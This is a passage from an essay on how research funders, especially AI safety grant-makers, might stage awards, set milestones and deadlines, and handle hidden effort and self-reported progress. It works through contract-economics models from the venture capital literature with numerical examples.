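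The formula already includes the loss from good projects that the funder stops by mistake. In the example, the funder loses £1 million by stopping a good project and saves £200,000 by stopping a failing one, so each mistake cancels the savings from five correct decisions to stop. The loss would be smaller if another funder took the project on, and larger if the team's failure discouraged others from trying the idea.

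A funder will find it difficult to learn how many of these mistakes it makes. It can count the projects that passed and then failed, but a project it stopped usually leaves no result behind. Venture capitalists get more feedback when they turn companies away, since a rival may invest and the company may become famous. Kerr and colleagues mention that Bessemer Ventures, a firm that turned down Google, publishes an "anti-portfolio" of the successful companies it missed. A research funder could learn something similar by continuing a few projects that had failed the gate, at random, and following them to the end, though few would enjoy explaining this to their auditors. (The accuracy of real interim reviews is an empirical matter, and pass rates of 80% and 30% are only an illustration.)

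### A short award followed by an open application

A funder can get nearly the same option from a renewable one-year award of £100,000. The funder still pays C1, sees what happened, and chooses whether to pay C2. The formula does not change if the same people would judge the same evidence on the same day.

The renewal application usually has to come earlier. Under NSF's rules, it would rely on evidence available by month six, although the saving starts only at month twelve. If failures show within two years, as in the first column of the table, this timing lowers the project's value from +20 to −20. With a contractual gate, the funder can use results from the whole year, unless it needs months to review them.

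Even if the project passes its review, the next funding round may never open, as happened to teams that had hoped for a second round of the Alignment Project in 2026. If the chance of this is more than about 11%, the project is no longer worth starting, even with a gate as good as the one in the example. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014) study this problem among start-ups in *Financing Risk and Innovation*. Investors who expect money to be scarce later can protect a company by giving it more at the beginning, but then they can save less by abandoning it. In their model, the risk is greatest for the most innovative companies.

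A contractual gate gives some protection because the funder has set the second £200,000 aside, but that protection is weak if the agreement makes the money subject to next year's budget. A short award can work almost as well if several funders would consider the project, since the team then does not depend on any one of them opening a funding round.

Comparing the team with its rivals raises the standard it has to meet. If the best rejected rival would return £1.50 for every pound, the team needs a 25% chance of success to deserve the money, up from 17%. A funder can also make this comparison at a contractual gate, but someone has to find the rivals.

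Outside evaluation may also help. Kerr and colleagues report that venture capital firms often bring in a new investor at each round so that an outsider evaluates the company. An open application with new reviewers gives a research project roughly the same kind of check.

### Starting many projects and continuing few

With a fixed budget, the right to stop lets a funder start more projects. If the funder in the example has £3.6 million, it can pay for twelve projects with single awards, and on average 2.4 will succeed. With a gate at s = 0.8 and f = 0.3, it can start twenty, continue eight, and expect 3.2 successes. With the weaker gate, s = 0.6 and f = 0.5, it can expect about 2.1 successes if it stops every project that fails the gate, which is fewer than with no gate. This assumes that the extra projects are as good as the first twelve. A funder that has already picked the best applications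 will probably find that the next eight are worse.

Venture capital firms have staged their funding for decades. Gompers (1995), in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, studied a random sample of 794 companies backed by venture capital. Investors checked more often on companies in industries with few tangible assets and a lot of research and development, and kept the option to stop funding those with little chance of going public. They may have been monitoring the founders as well as learning about the idea, so the pattern doesn't show how much the learning alone was worth. Wolf (2018), in *Informative Milestones in Experimentation*, cites an earlier sample in which 72.8% of venture contracts involved staging. In Wolf's own numerical results, staging is more likely to be worthwhile when a project's initial chance of success is low.

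Venture capital returns explain why investors fund companies in stages. Kerr and colleagues looked at American start-ups that first received early-stage venture capital between 1985 and 2009. About 55% ended at a loss, while the 6% that returned more than five times the investment produced about half of all gross returns. At one successful firm, partners' scores for each company at the first investment had a correlation of only 0.1 with its eventual performance. Those scores cover only companies the firm chose to back, so the partners may have been better at rejecting hopeless ones. They still could not tell which of the companies they backed would do best, which is a good reason to invest a little first and then reassess, though it doesn't show that the reassessments were accurate.

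Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf give an example of how much the right to stop can be worth. A company needs $11 million and has a 1% chance of being worth $1 billion, so investing loses $1 million on average. An experiment has a one-in-ten chance of good news, which would raise the company's chance of success to 10%. Otherwise, the company is certain to fail. After good news, investing the $11 million returns $100 million on average. The experiment is therefore worth up to $8.9 million, even though nine in ten of the companies that pass will still fail.

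A funder that wants breakthroughs may choose differently from one that wants the most value overall. *Fostering breakthrough technologies* (Vilkkumaa et al., 2015) modelled both aims. To get the most exceptional projects, a funder should start many and abandon a high proportion of them. To get the highest expected value from the whole portfolio, it should start fewer and give them long-term funding. The two aims conflict most when initial evaluations are inaccurate but reviews become accurate soon after projects start. *Risk-informed project selection for developing breakthrough technologies* (Parkkali, 2024) attributes the first policy's lower expected value partly to the cost of evaluating so many projects and partly to the money spent on those the funder abandons.

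Many AI safety funders will recognise the difficulty of judging projects at the start. They have less reason to expect reviews to become accurate soon, and unless reviews do, starting many projects mostly means paying for many first years without learning much about which to continue.

Research grants also lack some of the things that make staging work for venture capital. An investor who gets in early can own a larger share of the few companies that succeed, and can use sales or a rival's offer to help estimate what a company is worth. A foundation gets no money back from a successful alignment method and has to make its own estimate of V, so two sensible funders could disagree about whether to stop after the same failed gate. Even in business, staging suits some fields better than others. Kerr and colleagues contrast biotechnology, where drug companies buy projects that have passed an early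 test, with clean energy, where few such buyers exist and many technologies have to be built at full scale before anyone knows whether they work.

Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018), in *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, found that as early tests became cheaper, investors gave a little money to more start-ups, which they were more likely to abandon. Complex technologies, where first experiments cost more and reveal less, made up a smaller share of innovation. An AI safety funder that staged all its grants could similarly come to favour tests of today's models over questions that take five years to answer, without ever deciding that the longer questions mattered less. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf suggest that universities and governments, which do not need to make a profit, take on valuable projects that are too expensive to test early. That helps only if they do not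 use one-year gates themselves.

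## Paying for milestones when effort is hidden

A right to stop funding can be worth having even if researchers would do the same work under any terms, but economists who study contracts usually assume that the terms affect how people work. A researcher has a reason to work now if success brings a bonus, but also a reason to wait if more money is promised for next year. In *Venture Capital Financing, Moral Hazard and Learning*, Bergemann and Hege (1997) modeled how these motives interact when an investor backs a start-up, and a simple case of their model also applies to a research grant.

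### How large the bonus has to be

Each quarter the funder gives the researcher £50,000, which the researcher can spend on the agreed project or divert. An entrepreneur might take diverted money home, but a grantee is more likely to spend it on other work of their own. Open Philanthropy worried in 2017 that some AI safety researchers would do this. If the researcher spends the money on the project, the project has a 10% chance of succeeding that quarter, and success ends both the project and the funding. Diverted money does nothing for the project but is worth £50,000 to the researcher.

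The funder sees a success as soon as it happens. It cannot see how the researcher used the money, and it cannot fine a researcher who fails, so it can only promise a bonus for success.

In the last quarter, a bonus of b is worth 0.1b on average to a researcher who works. Diverting the money is worth 50 (in thousands of pounds), so b has to be 500. The researcher then expects 50 from that quarter whether they work or divert the money.

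With two quarters left, a bonus of 500 is too small. A researcher who works now expects 50 from the bonus, plus a 0.9 chance of reaching the last quarter, which is worth 50, for a total of 95. Diverting the money now and working in the last quarter gives 100. A researcher who succeeds now forfeits the last quarter's 50, so the bonus has to rise by that amount, to 550.

The same reasoning works for any number of quarters. Suppose n quarters are left, and those after the current one are together worth 50(n − 1) to the researcher. Working is just as good as diverting when

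0.1b + 0.9 × 50(n − 1) = 50 + 50(n − 1),

which gives

b = 500 + 50(n − 1).

Either choice is then worth 50n. With eight quarters left, the bonus is £850,000 and the researcher expects to receive £400,000. The funder has already paid for the research, so all of the £400,000 is agency rent, which is the amount the funder must give the researcher, beyond the cost of the work, to make working on the project the best choice. It equals what the researcher could get by diverting all eight payments.

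The bonus falls by £50,000 each quarter because less future funding is at stake. A fixed prize works badly, though it would be simpler. If the prize were £500,000 throughout, the researcher would divert the money for seven quarters and work in the eighth. To make the researcher work from the start, a fixed prize would have to be about £1.05 million, which would cost the funder about £595,000 on average instead of £400,000.

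### Why deadlines appear

Eight quarters of work have a 57% chance of success. Funding stops when the project succeeds, so the research costs about £285,000 on average, which is less than the rent.

Suppose the funder values success at £1.2 million. If it could see the work and pay for it directly, each quarter would cost £50,000 and return £120,000 on average, so the funder should continue until the project succeeded. When effort is hidden, an eight-quarter agreement loses the funder about £1,000. The best length is four quarters, which gains it about £41,000. A fifth quarter would certainly raise the rent by £50,000, but the funder would gain only about £46,000 from it on average, because that quarter would be needed only if the first four had failed.

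The funder therefore stops funding the project after a year, even though it knows the project is good. The researcher has done everything asked, and the idea is as promising as it was at the start. The model includes no review, but someone who saw only that the funding had stopped might wrongly conclude that a review had found a weakness.

The funder will also want to extend its own deadline. At the end of the year, it could offer one more quarter with a £500,000 bonus. The research and the bonus together would cost it £100,000 on average, and it would expect £120,000 back. But if the researcher expects the extension, every earlier bonus has to be £50,000 higher.

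In *Deadlines in Product Development*, Zhang (2015) modeled this problem over two periods, with a company that can commit to stopping and its product developer. Companies may make this commitment by publishing review dates that are laborious to change, or by promising customers a launch date. In Zhang's model, hard deadlines are more useful when success is worth less to the company or when the project looks doubtful at the start. They can also be more useful when the developer is more productive, because a good developer's failure in the first period is stronger evidence against the product, and the company would have to offer a very large bonus to keep the developer working.

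Zhang also surveyed 105 people with product development experience. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave an average of 3.8 to the statement that some products are still worth continuing when the deadline arrives. The result fits the model, but it is only their opinion of projects they may have been fond of.

### When the project may be impossible

So far both sides have known that the project can succeed, which is seldom true in research. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that the project is feasible. If it is, each quarter of work has the same 0.1 chance of success, and otherwise the project can never succeed. Each quarter of work without success then lowers the chance that the project is feasible, to about 47% after one quarter and about 32% after seven.

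Hidden effort can also make the funder too pessimistic. If the researcher secretly diverts the first quarter's money, the funder sees no success and lowers its estimate from 50% to 47%. The researcher still believes 50%, because they know nobody has tried anything yet. The funder has set the next bonus for a less promising project, so the bonus is larger than this researcher needs. Bergemann and Hege call the extra payment that prevents this diversion a learning rent.

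The table gives the bonus and the rent in both cases, in thousands of pounds.

| Quarters left | Bonus, surely feasible | Rent, surely feasible | Bonus, 50% feasible at the start | Rent, 50% feasible at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 850 | 400 | 1,895 | 498 |
| 6 | 750 | 300 | 1,795 | 353 |
| 4 | 650 | 200 | 1,695 | 222 |
| 2 | 550 | 100 | 1,595 | 104 |
| 1 | 500 | 50 | 1,545 | 50 |

The first bonus more than doubles, mainly because the researcher is now only half as likely to earn it. The rent rises by £98,000, all because the researcher controls what the funder learns. If the funder could see the researcher's true beliefs, the rent would still be £400,000.

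Doubt about feasibility also makes short awards look worse. Suppose success is worth £3 million. Each quarter's work costs £50,000 and is worth funding as long as the chance that the project is feasible is above one in six, so the project should run for sixteen quarters without success before it is abandoned. Now suppose that the funder commits to one quarter at a time and has to at least break even in each. The quarter's expected value has to cover £50,000 for the funder and another £50,000 to make working worthwhile for the researcher, so funding stops when the chance falls below one in three, after at most seven quarters.

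A long agreement does better because the funder can use gains in the early quarters to cover losses in the later ones. If it only has to break even over the whole agreement, it can afford eight full quarters. That is more than seven but only half of sixteen, because the rent keeps growing. Bergemann and Hege found that, in general, long-term contracts extend the funding but may still end it too early. A programme of one-year grants in which each renewal must be justified on its own resembles the short contracts, though a grant-maker can be more patient than an investor.

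In this model, the funder doesn't need to pay the research money in stages. Bergemann and Hege point out that with the right bonuses, the researcher will use the money as agreed even if it arrives all at once. They say that staging becomes the best arrangement only when the model has several signals of progress instead of a single final success.

### When watching more closely backfires

A funder who stays close to a project to avoid these rents may end up worse off. In *The Financing of Innovation*, Bergemann and Hege (2001) compared an investor who sees how the entrepreneur uses the money, but cannot prove it in court, with one who sees nothing. They found that both the investor and the entrepreneur are better off when the investor sees nothing.

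If the researcher diverts a quarter's money and the funder notices, both know that the idea is still untested and looks as promising as it did three months ago. If it was worth funding then, it still is, so the researcher can do the same next quarter. To a researcher who discounts the future at 2% a quarter, receiving £50,000 every quarter for ever is worth about £2.5 million, which is more than many projects could pay as a bonus. The funder can only make diversion less attractive by releasing money more slowly. In the model, it funds the project with a falling probability until it releases very little money.

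A funder that cannot see the researcher's effort becomes more pessimistic after every quarter without success, even if the researcher did no work. Diverting the money therefore uses up one of the researcher's limited number of chances. Not seeing the effort holds the funder to a deadline it could not otherwise have kept. The funder still has to pay the learning rent, but in the 2001 version of the paper the deadline is always worth more than the rent. The abstract of the journal version, *The Financing of Innovation* (Bergemann and Hege, 2005), describes a trade-off between the two ways of funding, without the earlier claim that one is better for both sides. Funding ends too early in both cases.

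For a research funder, the weakest part of this argument is the assumption that the investor will overlook past diversion. Bergemann and Hege's investor decides only on how promising the project looks now, and does not punish the entrepreneur for the missing quarter. They defend this by showing that the outcome is the same if the two sides can always renegotiate. A real grants officer who discovered that a team had spent three months on something else would probably trust that team less, and might fund another group with a similar idea. The investor in the model can't switch, because the entrepreneur owns the idea. Close contact between AISI's experts and the Alignment Project's grantees is therefore unlikely to do the harm that the model predicts, if the funder is willing to act on what the experts see.

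In *Incentives for Experimenting Agents* (Hörner and Samuelson, 2013), the funder also cannot commit to future decisions, but it can treat the researcher differently depending on what has happened before. As in the simple model, every extra pound the researcher expects to receive after a failure adds a pound to the bonus for success today. In the efficient outcomes, the researcher works as hard as possible for an initial period, and then the relationship switches to the worst terms that both sides would still accept. The prospect of those terms lowers the bonus needed to motivate work now. Zhang describes this funder as slowing the experiments because it cannot commit to a deadline. A slow second year may therefore be a substitute for a firm end date, and may not reflect the quality of the first year's results.

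### When the funder cannot tell how good the researcher is

*Optimal Contracts for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) adds the assumption that the researcher knows whether their ability is high or low, but the funder does not. A high-ability researcher succeeds faster if the project is feasible. The funder offers two contracts and lets the researcher choose.

The able researcher gets to work for the efficient length of time, but the less able one has to stop too early, when the project may still be worth continuing. The funder shortens the less able researcher's contract because an able researcher might otherwise take it and collect rewards meant for someone who finds success harder. A shorter contract makes doing so less profitable.

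Abler researchers do not always deserve more time. Suppose two researchers each have a project with a 50% chance of being feasible. If the projects are feasible, one researcher has a 10% chance of success each quarter and the other has a 20% chance. After eight quarters without success, the slower researcher's project still has a 30% chance of being feasible, while the faster one's has a 14% chance. The slower researcher is now slightly more likely to succeed in the next quarter (3.0% against 2.9%). A funder that sets every team's gate at one year will have very different amounts of evidence about these two projects.

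In the model of Halac and colleagues, the distortion disappears if the funder can see either ability or effort. Hidden effort alone causes no distortion because the funder in the model can charge the researcher in advance. In the eight-quarter example, the funder could recover the whole rent by selling the agreement for £400,000. Few researchers could pay that much to receive a grant, so a research funder has to accept the rent even if it knows exactly how able each researcher is.

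### Rewarding a milestone with the right to continue

Now suppose the project has two stages. The researcher first has to build a working prototype, which both sides can verify, and then turn it into a finished method. Each stage works like the simple project, with £50,000 of funding and a 0.1 chance of finishing the stage in each quarter.

In the last quarter allowed for the prototype, the researcher needs a reward worth £500,000 for building it. A second stage carries a rent of £50,000 per quarter, which the funder has to pay anyway to get the work done. If that stage lasts ten quarters, reaching it is already worth £500,000 to the researcher, so the funder needs to pay nothing for the prototype itself. Adding £500,000 in cash would give the researcher £1 million, twice the reward needed.

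If the second stage lasts only four quarters, it is worth £200,000 and the funder has to add £300,000 in cash. If the prototype comes early, the reward has to be larger, and the second stage therefore longer, because the researcher gives up the rest of the first stage. With four quarters of the first stage left, the prototype must be worth £650,000, or a second stage of thirteen quarters.

*Experimentation in Organizations* (Moroni, 2014) found a similar pattern in a model of several people working on a project with several milestones. The manager prefers to reward early success with more responsibility and more time for later work, and pays a cash bonus early in the project only if giving that person more responsibility would do harm. Extra time costs the manager little because she would otherwise cut the later work too short to save on rents.

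Suppose the funder wants to give the researcher an extra £100,000 for the prototype. It can pay when the prototype is built, or it can increase the final bonus by an amount worth £100,000 on average to someone who has just built the prototype. Both give the researcher the same reason to build it, but the larger bonus also gives them more reason to finish the project. In models where a milestone reveals nothing about the next stage, the funder therefore does best to hold all payments to a single researcher until the end. This works only if the researcher trusts the funder to pay and doesn't need the money sooner.

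Wolf shows that this advice fails when the milestone is informative about the project's quality. In Wolf's model, good projects tend to reach the first milestone sooner than bad ones, and only good projects can complete the second stage. Reaching the milestone late is therefore a bad sign, and the funder has to offer a larger final bonus to keep the researcher working on a project that now looks doubtful. A researcher who secretly started late knows that the delay isn't evidence against the project, and gains from the larger bonus. The more valuable the second stage is, the more tempting it is to start late.

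In Wolf's model, the reward under the best contract depends on when the researcher delivers the prototype. For an early prototype, the reward is a long second stage and no cash. For later prototypes, the second stage is shorter and cash makes up more of the reward, because cash does not become more valuable to a researcher who has misled the funder. If the funder can hire someone else, it pays for a very late prototype in cash and gives the second stage to a new researcher. If the prototype does not arrive by a final date, the project ends.

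Wolf's result makes it difficult for a funder to use the same gate both to reward researchers and to decide what to fund. When a milestone is more informative about a project's prospects, the funder has more reason to hold a review there, but the researcher also has more to gain by manipulating when it arrives. It is easier to tie rewards to a milestone that is unrelated to later prospects, but such a milestone doesn't help the funder decide what to fund.

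### Whether to split a project at all

Milestones can also slow a project down. The team working on hidden abilities might spend months making a prototype presentable when it would rather work directly on the full method. Kim (2025), in *Managing a Project by Splitting it into Pieces*, compares a project that needs one large breakthrough with the same project divided into two parts, each needing a smaller breakthrough. The funder can extend the deadline after verifying that the researcher has completed the first part.

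Suppose the direct route needs one large breakthrough, which takes ten quarters on average, and the divided route needs two smaller ones, which take five quarters each. Both routes take the same time on average, but the direct route is more likely to succeed when the deadline is close. With one quarter left, it has about a 10% chance, while the divided route has less than 2% because it needs both breakthroughs in that time. With twenty quarters left, the divided route is slightly more likely to succeed, at 91% against 86%, even without an extension.

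When the two routes are equally fast, Kim's answer depends on how much success is worth compared with the running cost. If success is worth little, the funder sets a short deadline and leaves the project whole. If it is worth a lot, the funder divides the project, because it can promise more time to a researcher who has shown that they are working. For values in between, the funder starts with the divided project and sets an intermediate deadline. A researcher who completes the first part by then gets an extension. Otherwise, the researcher switches to the direct route for the remaining time.

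If dividing the project makes each part take 6.25 quarters instead of 5, the divided route takes 2.5 quarters longer on average and costs another £125,000. Kim's conclusions stay much the same when dividing the project slows it only slightly. If it slows the project a lot, the funder leaves the project whole unless success is very valuable. In that case, the funder starts with the direct route, switches to the divided one to check on the researcher, and returns to the direct route as the deadline approaches.

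Kim suggests that this explains why companies usually divide applied research such as drug development into stages, while basic research is often left whole. Kim's example is the US National Institutes of Health's R01 grant, which supports "a discrete, specified, circumscribed project". The explanation depends on basic research having a lower immediate return, and it leaves out the benefits to everyone else. A philanthropic funder would count those benefits. If it thinks a five-year question in AI safety is extremely valuable, then under Kim's model it has a reason to want a checkpoint, unless dividing the project slows the work a lot.

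The checkpoint in the model is also better than most researchers could offer, because completing the first part proves that the researcher has worked and takes the project halfway to the end. A prototype that catches eight out of ten easy test models may do neither, since the team might have had most of it already and might still have to start again for more capable systems. A funder that cannot identify an intermediate result that the final one depends on would probably do better not to split the project.

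### How well research grants fit

Research grants rarely pay a bonus for success, let alone one of £850,000. Some, like DSIT's, can even leave a team with less money if it solves its problem early. In the simple model, a researcher who thought only about money would never work on a project that paid no bonus for success.

The funder could remove part of the problem by letting a successful team keep the rest of its grant for research of its own choosing. The bonus formula includes 500 to pay for the work and 50(n − 1) to make up for lost funding. A team that keeps its grant loses no funding, so the bonus no longer needs the second part. A single award with few restrictions already allows this.

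Renewal can take the place of a bonus, because it gives the researcher more funding after a good result. How strongly it motivates depends on how much reaching the milestone raises the chance of renewal. Suppose a renewal is worth £500,000 to a researcher. If the funder renews 80% of the teams that reach their milestone and 70% of those that do not, reaching the milestone is worth only £50,000. Researchers have little reason to work towards the milestone if the funder renews nearly everyone or may not open another round.

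Reputation is another reward, and it comes from people other than the funder. A good paper helps a researcher find a job or another grant even if the original funder never supports them again. But other people reward results they can recognise and admire, which may not be the results the funder wanted.

The rents in the simple model are also too large for most grants. The model assumes that diverted money is worth its full amount to the researcher. But £50,000 of salary and computing spent on a favourite side project might be worth only £10,000 to someone who also likes the main project. Every figure then falls by four-fifths, making the first bonus for eight quarters £170,000 and the rent £80,000. The rent also depends on how the researcher is paid. Moroni's workers do not depend on a flow of money from the manager that they could divert, and a bonus that just compensates them for their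 effort leaves no rent if everyone knows that the task is possible. This arrangement is closer to a prize competition than to a grant, which pays salaries during the work.

Halac and colleagues assume that the researcher does not care about success for its own sake, which is hard to believe of someone who has chosen to work on AI safety. Suppose that diverted money is worth £10,000 a quarter and that the researcher values solving the problem at £210,000. The researcher will then work from the first quarter without a bonus, even though success ends the funding. If the researcher values solving it at only £120,000, they will put off the work until the last two of the eight quarters. A deadline can therefore help people who care about a problem but have other interesting things to do.

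*Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) studies an investor and an entrepreneur who both want success as soon as possible and disagree only about how to search for it. Thinking of new approaches takes effort from the entrepreneur, who therefore tries too few and spends too long on each. If both know how hard the problem is, the investor offers a larger share for early success, because an approach tried early can still succeed later. If they do not know, each month without success suggests that the problem is hard, and the investor may have to raise the share to keep the entrepreneur searching. Together, these two effects can produce a contract that tolerates early failure.

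Wu's version of the problem may be more realistic for a team like the one working on hidden abilities. The researchers are unlikely to spend the grant on something unrelated. They are more likely to spend eighteen months improving their first detection method when they should have tried three others. A milestone that requires a better score from that method would encourage them to keep working on it.

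## Contracts when only the researcher knows the progress

A funder that offers second-stage funding in return for a working prototype has to find out whether the prototype works. Usually the funder reads a report by the team that built it, and the team knows that its funding depends on the answer. Software managers have the same problem. In a 2006 survey of software practitioners, 86% said they had come across false reports, most often in estimates and status updates.

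### Two breakthroughs, one of them hidden

Green and Taylor (2016), in *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, cite that survey and ask what a funder should do if it cannot check progress at all. The project in their model needs two breakthroughs in sequence. Only the researcher sees the first, which is worth nothing to the funder by itself. The second completes the project, so everyone can see it. The researcher can work or secretly divert the money, as in the simpler model of hidden effort. Both sides know that the project can succeed, so slow progress is not evidence against the idea.

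Suppose the research costs £200,000 a year, the researcher gets the full value of any money they divert, and the finished project is worth £1.2 million to the funder. Each breakthrough takes a year of work on average and is equally likely to come at any moment.

A single final deadline works badly here because a researcher who is far behind near the end will give up on the project and keep taking the money. With two months left, a researcher who has made neither breakthrough has about a 1.2% chance of making both. Even if the bonus were the full £1.2 million, that chance would be worth only about £15,000, while diverting two months' money is worth £33,000.

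The funder would like to stop earlier if there is no first breakthrough. Suppose it announces that it will ask about progress in month eight, fund anyone who has made the breakthrough for 18 more months, and stop funding everyone else. A researcher who hasn't made the breakthrough would then get £300,000 of diverted money by lying and nothing by telling the truth.

The funder could remove this temptation by paying £300,000 to any researcher who admits to making no progress. Researchers would then tell the truth, but those who had made no progress would stop working on a project that both sides know is good.

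### A soft deadline and a period of probation

The best contract keeps these researchers working by setting a soft deadline, after which funding may end, instead of a date when it certainly will. In the example, the contract guarantees funding until the soft deadline at 7.6 months and requires no reports before then. If the project is still unfinished at that point, the funder asks whether the researcher has made the first breakthrough.

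A researcher who reports a breakthrough gets another 17.6 months to finish, and then funding is certain to end. If there is no breakthrough to report, the researcher goes on probation. The funder keeps paying, but each month it ends the project with a probability of about 5.5%. If the breakthrough comes during probation, the researcher reports it at once and gets the same 17.6 months.

Two conditions make this work. Let u be what a researcher without the breakthrough expects to gain from the rest of the agreement, and w what a researcher expects just after truthfully reporting one. Breakthroughs arrive at rate λ, and diverted money is worth φ a year. Working is at least as good as diverting if

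λ(w − u) ≥ φ.

The left-hand side is the chance of a breakthrough multiplied by what the researcher gains from it. The second condition prevents false reports. If D is the time that the funder allows after a report of progress, a researcher who lies can divert money for that long, so honesty requires

φD ≤ u.

The funder wants both conditions to hold with equality, because a larger w would cost more money without making success more likely, and a shorter D would leave less time for the second breakthrough.

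Before the soft deadline, u falls by φ a year, and D has to fall with it. If this continued, a researcher who made the first breakthrough late would have almost no time to make the second. Probation stops the fall by having the funder end projects at a rate σ such that σu = φ. The expected loss from termination then equals the expected gain from a breakthrough, so u stays constant. In the example, the loss and the gain are each about £16,700 a month, u stays at £293,000, and w is £493,000.

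Green and Taylor also derive the level at which u should stop falling. With c as the yearly cost of the research and Π as the value of the finished project, the time allowed after a report during probation satisfies

(λD + 2)e^(−λD) = (λΠ − 2c)/(λΠ − c).

Here the right-hand side is 0.8, which gives D = 1.47 years, or 17.6 months. The rate of termination is 1/D.

Of every hundred researchers who go on probation, about 59 make the first breakthrough before the funder stops them, and about 46 finish the project. Probation lasts seven months on average. A researcher who has made the breakthrough has no reason to hide it, because 17.6 guaranteed months are worth more to someone halfway through the project than an open-ended period in which the funder might stop the work. A researcher who hasn't made it does equally well by lying or telling the truth, so the funder can just barely expect the truth.

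The random ending matters because a fixed end to probation would bring back the original problem, and everyone without progress would claim a breakthrough the day before. Instead of drawing lots every month, the funder can draw one date at random in advance and keep it secret.

Green and Taylor compare probation with the vague warnings that American research agencies give about late progress reports. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), for example, told grantees they risked losing some funding if a report was extremely late. The comparison is fairly loose, because such a rule penalises late paperwork, and a team with no results can still send its report on time.

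### Reporting setbacks

Researchers also report setbacks, which can be useful excuses. *Setbacks, Shutdowns, and Overruns* (Feng, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) studies a project that needs a fixed period of uninterrupted progress. Setbacks happen at random to people who are working properly, and each one sends the project back to the start. The researcher can invent a setback to explain lost time, or hide a real one, divert money for three months, and then claim it has only just happened.

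The best contract gives the researcher a time budget. Suppose the project needs 12 months without a setback and the funder allows 24. A setback in month 9 leaves 15 months, which is enough to start again, so the funder does nothing. A second setback in month 18 leaves 6 months. The funder then cancels the project with probability one half, and otherwise extends the remaining time to 12 months. If another setback comes three months after an extension, with 9 months left, the chance of a further extension is three quarters.

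In each case the average time remaining is the same before and after the report. A 50% chance of twelve months averages six months, which is what the researcher already had, so the researcher gains no time on average by inventing a setback. Delaying the report of a real setback doesn't help either, because the remaining time keeps shrinking and the final bonus is larger when more time is left.

A well-run project can receive several extensions, run years late, and still be cancelled. Feng and colleagues argue that good contracts cause some of the overruns and cancellations that people blame on incompetence. A reviewer therefore can't take a long delay as proof that the team has been idle. But their argument assumes everyone knows the project is worth finishing, and in research, repeated setbacks are often a reason to doubt the idea.

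Regular reports are unnecessary at the beginning of this project too. The funder can pay for the first twelve months without asking about progress, because a setback in that time would always leave enough of the budget to start again. The monthly reviews in the UK government's agreement for the Alignment Project would not improve incentives this early, though they would still help control spending.

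### Why a researcher might hide good news

Someone who needs a good report to keep their funding has a reason to exaggerate, but sometimes reporting good news costs them money. In *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings*, Li (2026) studied a project that may be good or bad, when neither the funder nor the researcher knows which at the start. Success is public and is more likely if the project is good. The researcher may also privately make a finding, such as a promising test result, which happens only if the project is good. A finding shows that the project is worth continuing but, unlike a breakthrough in the previous model, doesn't bring it closer to completion.

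In one of Li's examples, put into pounds, a quarter's work costs the researcher £10,000 in effort. The project has a 75% chance of being good. Each quarter, a good project has a 50% chance of success and a 10% chance of producing a finding, while a bad project has a 10% chance of success.

If the funder could see findings, it would offer a £36,800 bonus for success in each of the first three quarters and stop funding if there was still no finding after the third. After a finding, it would cut the bonus to £20,000, which is just enough to pay for the researcher's effort because the chance of success is then 50% each quarter.

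This contract fails if only the researcher can see the finding. A researcher who makes a finding in the first quarter and reports it earns only enough to cover the cost of their effort. They would expect to gain about £12,600 if they instead kept quiet and worked for the larger bonus in the next two quarters.

The funder therefore has to pay a researcher at least as much for reporting a finding as they could earn by hiding it. The best reward is exactly that amount, because a larger one also tempts researchers to shirk or to delay reporting. A researcher who has secretly done no work remains more optimistic about the project and so expects to collect the reward more often. Someone who already has a finding can report it later and still collect the reward.

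But the funder can provide that reward without asking for a report. It announces one schedule of bonuses in advance and pays the same amount whether or not the researcher has made a finding. Researchers who have made a finding are certain that the project is good, so they all value the remaining bonuses equally, no matter when they made it. A single schedule therefore gives all of them the right reward, and nobody gains by hiding or faking a finding.

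In the example, the bonus is £35,700 in the first quarter, £36,100 in the second, £36,800 in the third, and £20,000 after that. The first two bonuses can be slightly lower than the third because an early finding lets the researcher work for several quarters at the high bonus with a better chance of success. This extra incentive weakens as the high-bonus period runs out.

When the bonus falls to £20,000, a researcher without a finding stops, while one with a finding carries on until the project succeeds. After three quarters without success or a finding, the researcher thinks there is only a 27% chance that the project is good. The bonus is then worth about £4,200 a quarter on average, which is less than the effort costs. In this example, not seeing the findings costs the funder less than £20 per project.

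Li compares the result with practice at the NIH, which uses annual progress reports to decide whether to continue a project. The NIH usually sets the amount for each year when it first makes the award, and doesn't adjust it to the reported findings. The rule against cutting a team's reward after good news also applies to smaller funders. If a milestone report can lead to a smaller second tranche because the remaining work now looks easy, the team may well submit it late.

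The rest of the contract fits a research grant less well. In Li's model, the researcher stops voluntarily because the bonus has become too small to justify the effort. A grantee whose salary continues has no such reason to stop, and one who doubts the project may still prefer to keep the job and hope for a result. The end of funding is then a punishment, as in Green and Taylor's model, and the funder still has to ask how the work is going.

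Real findings, such as a prototype's score on small test models, are also rarely conclusive. Li found that a schedule fixed in advance is still nearly the best contract if a finding is almost conclusive, but could not give a general answer for weaker evidence.

Teams may have reason to hide success as well. If funding ends when a team solves its problem, as it might under the UK agreement, the team can gain by announcing the solution in month six instead of month three. Li shows that when researchers can delay announcing a success, the bonus should never rise over time, because otherwise they would wait for the highest payment.

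### Paying for proof that an idea fails

If the researcher finds that the project is bad and can prove it, the funder can pay for the proof and stop the project.

This example uses the same costs and chances of success as the last one, but a bad project now has a 20% chance each quarter of producing proof that it is bad. Li's formula gives a payment of £20,000 for success and about £44,000 for the proof. If the project is good, the 50% chance of £20,000 covers the £10,000 cost of the quarter's effort. If it is bad, the small chance of success and the chance of the larger payment for proof together cover the same cost. The researcher therefore has a reason to work in both cases, and gains nothing by waiting because the payments never rise.

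In this example, the funder pays more than twice as much for a demonstrated failure as for a success. It pays this much because the proof is hard to find and saves it from funding more work on a bad project. For the imagined team studying hidden abilities, the proof might be a small model that reliably evades every version of the method and that other researchers can test. The funder would have to be confident that this ruled out the whole approach, since a team can always produce a version of its method that fails.

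### When the team chooses what to report

So far the funder has written the contract, but applicants often suggest their own milestones. *Setting Interim Deadlines to Persuade* (Senkov, 2022) studies an extreme case in which the team controls all information about a two-stage project and wants the funding to last as long as possible. The team promises in advance what it will report and when, and it cannot lie. The funder can stop at any time. Neither side knows at the start whether the team will finish before a final date, after which the project is worthless.

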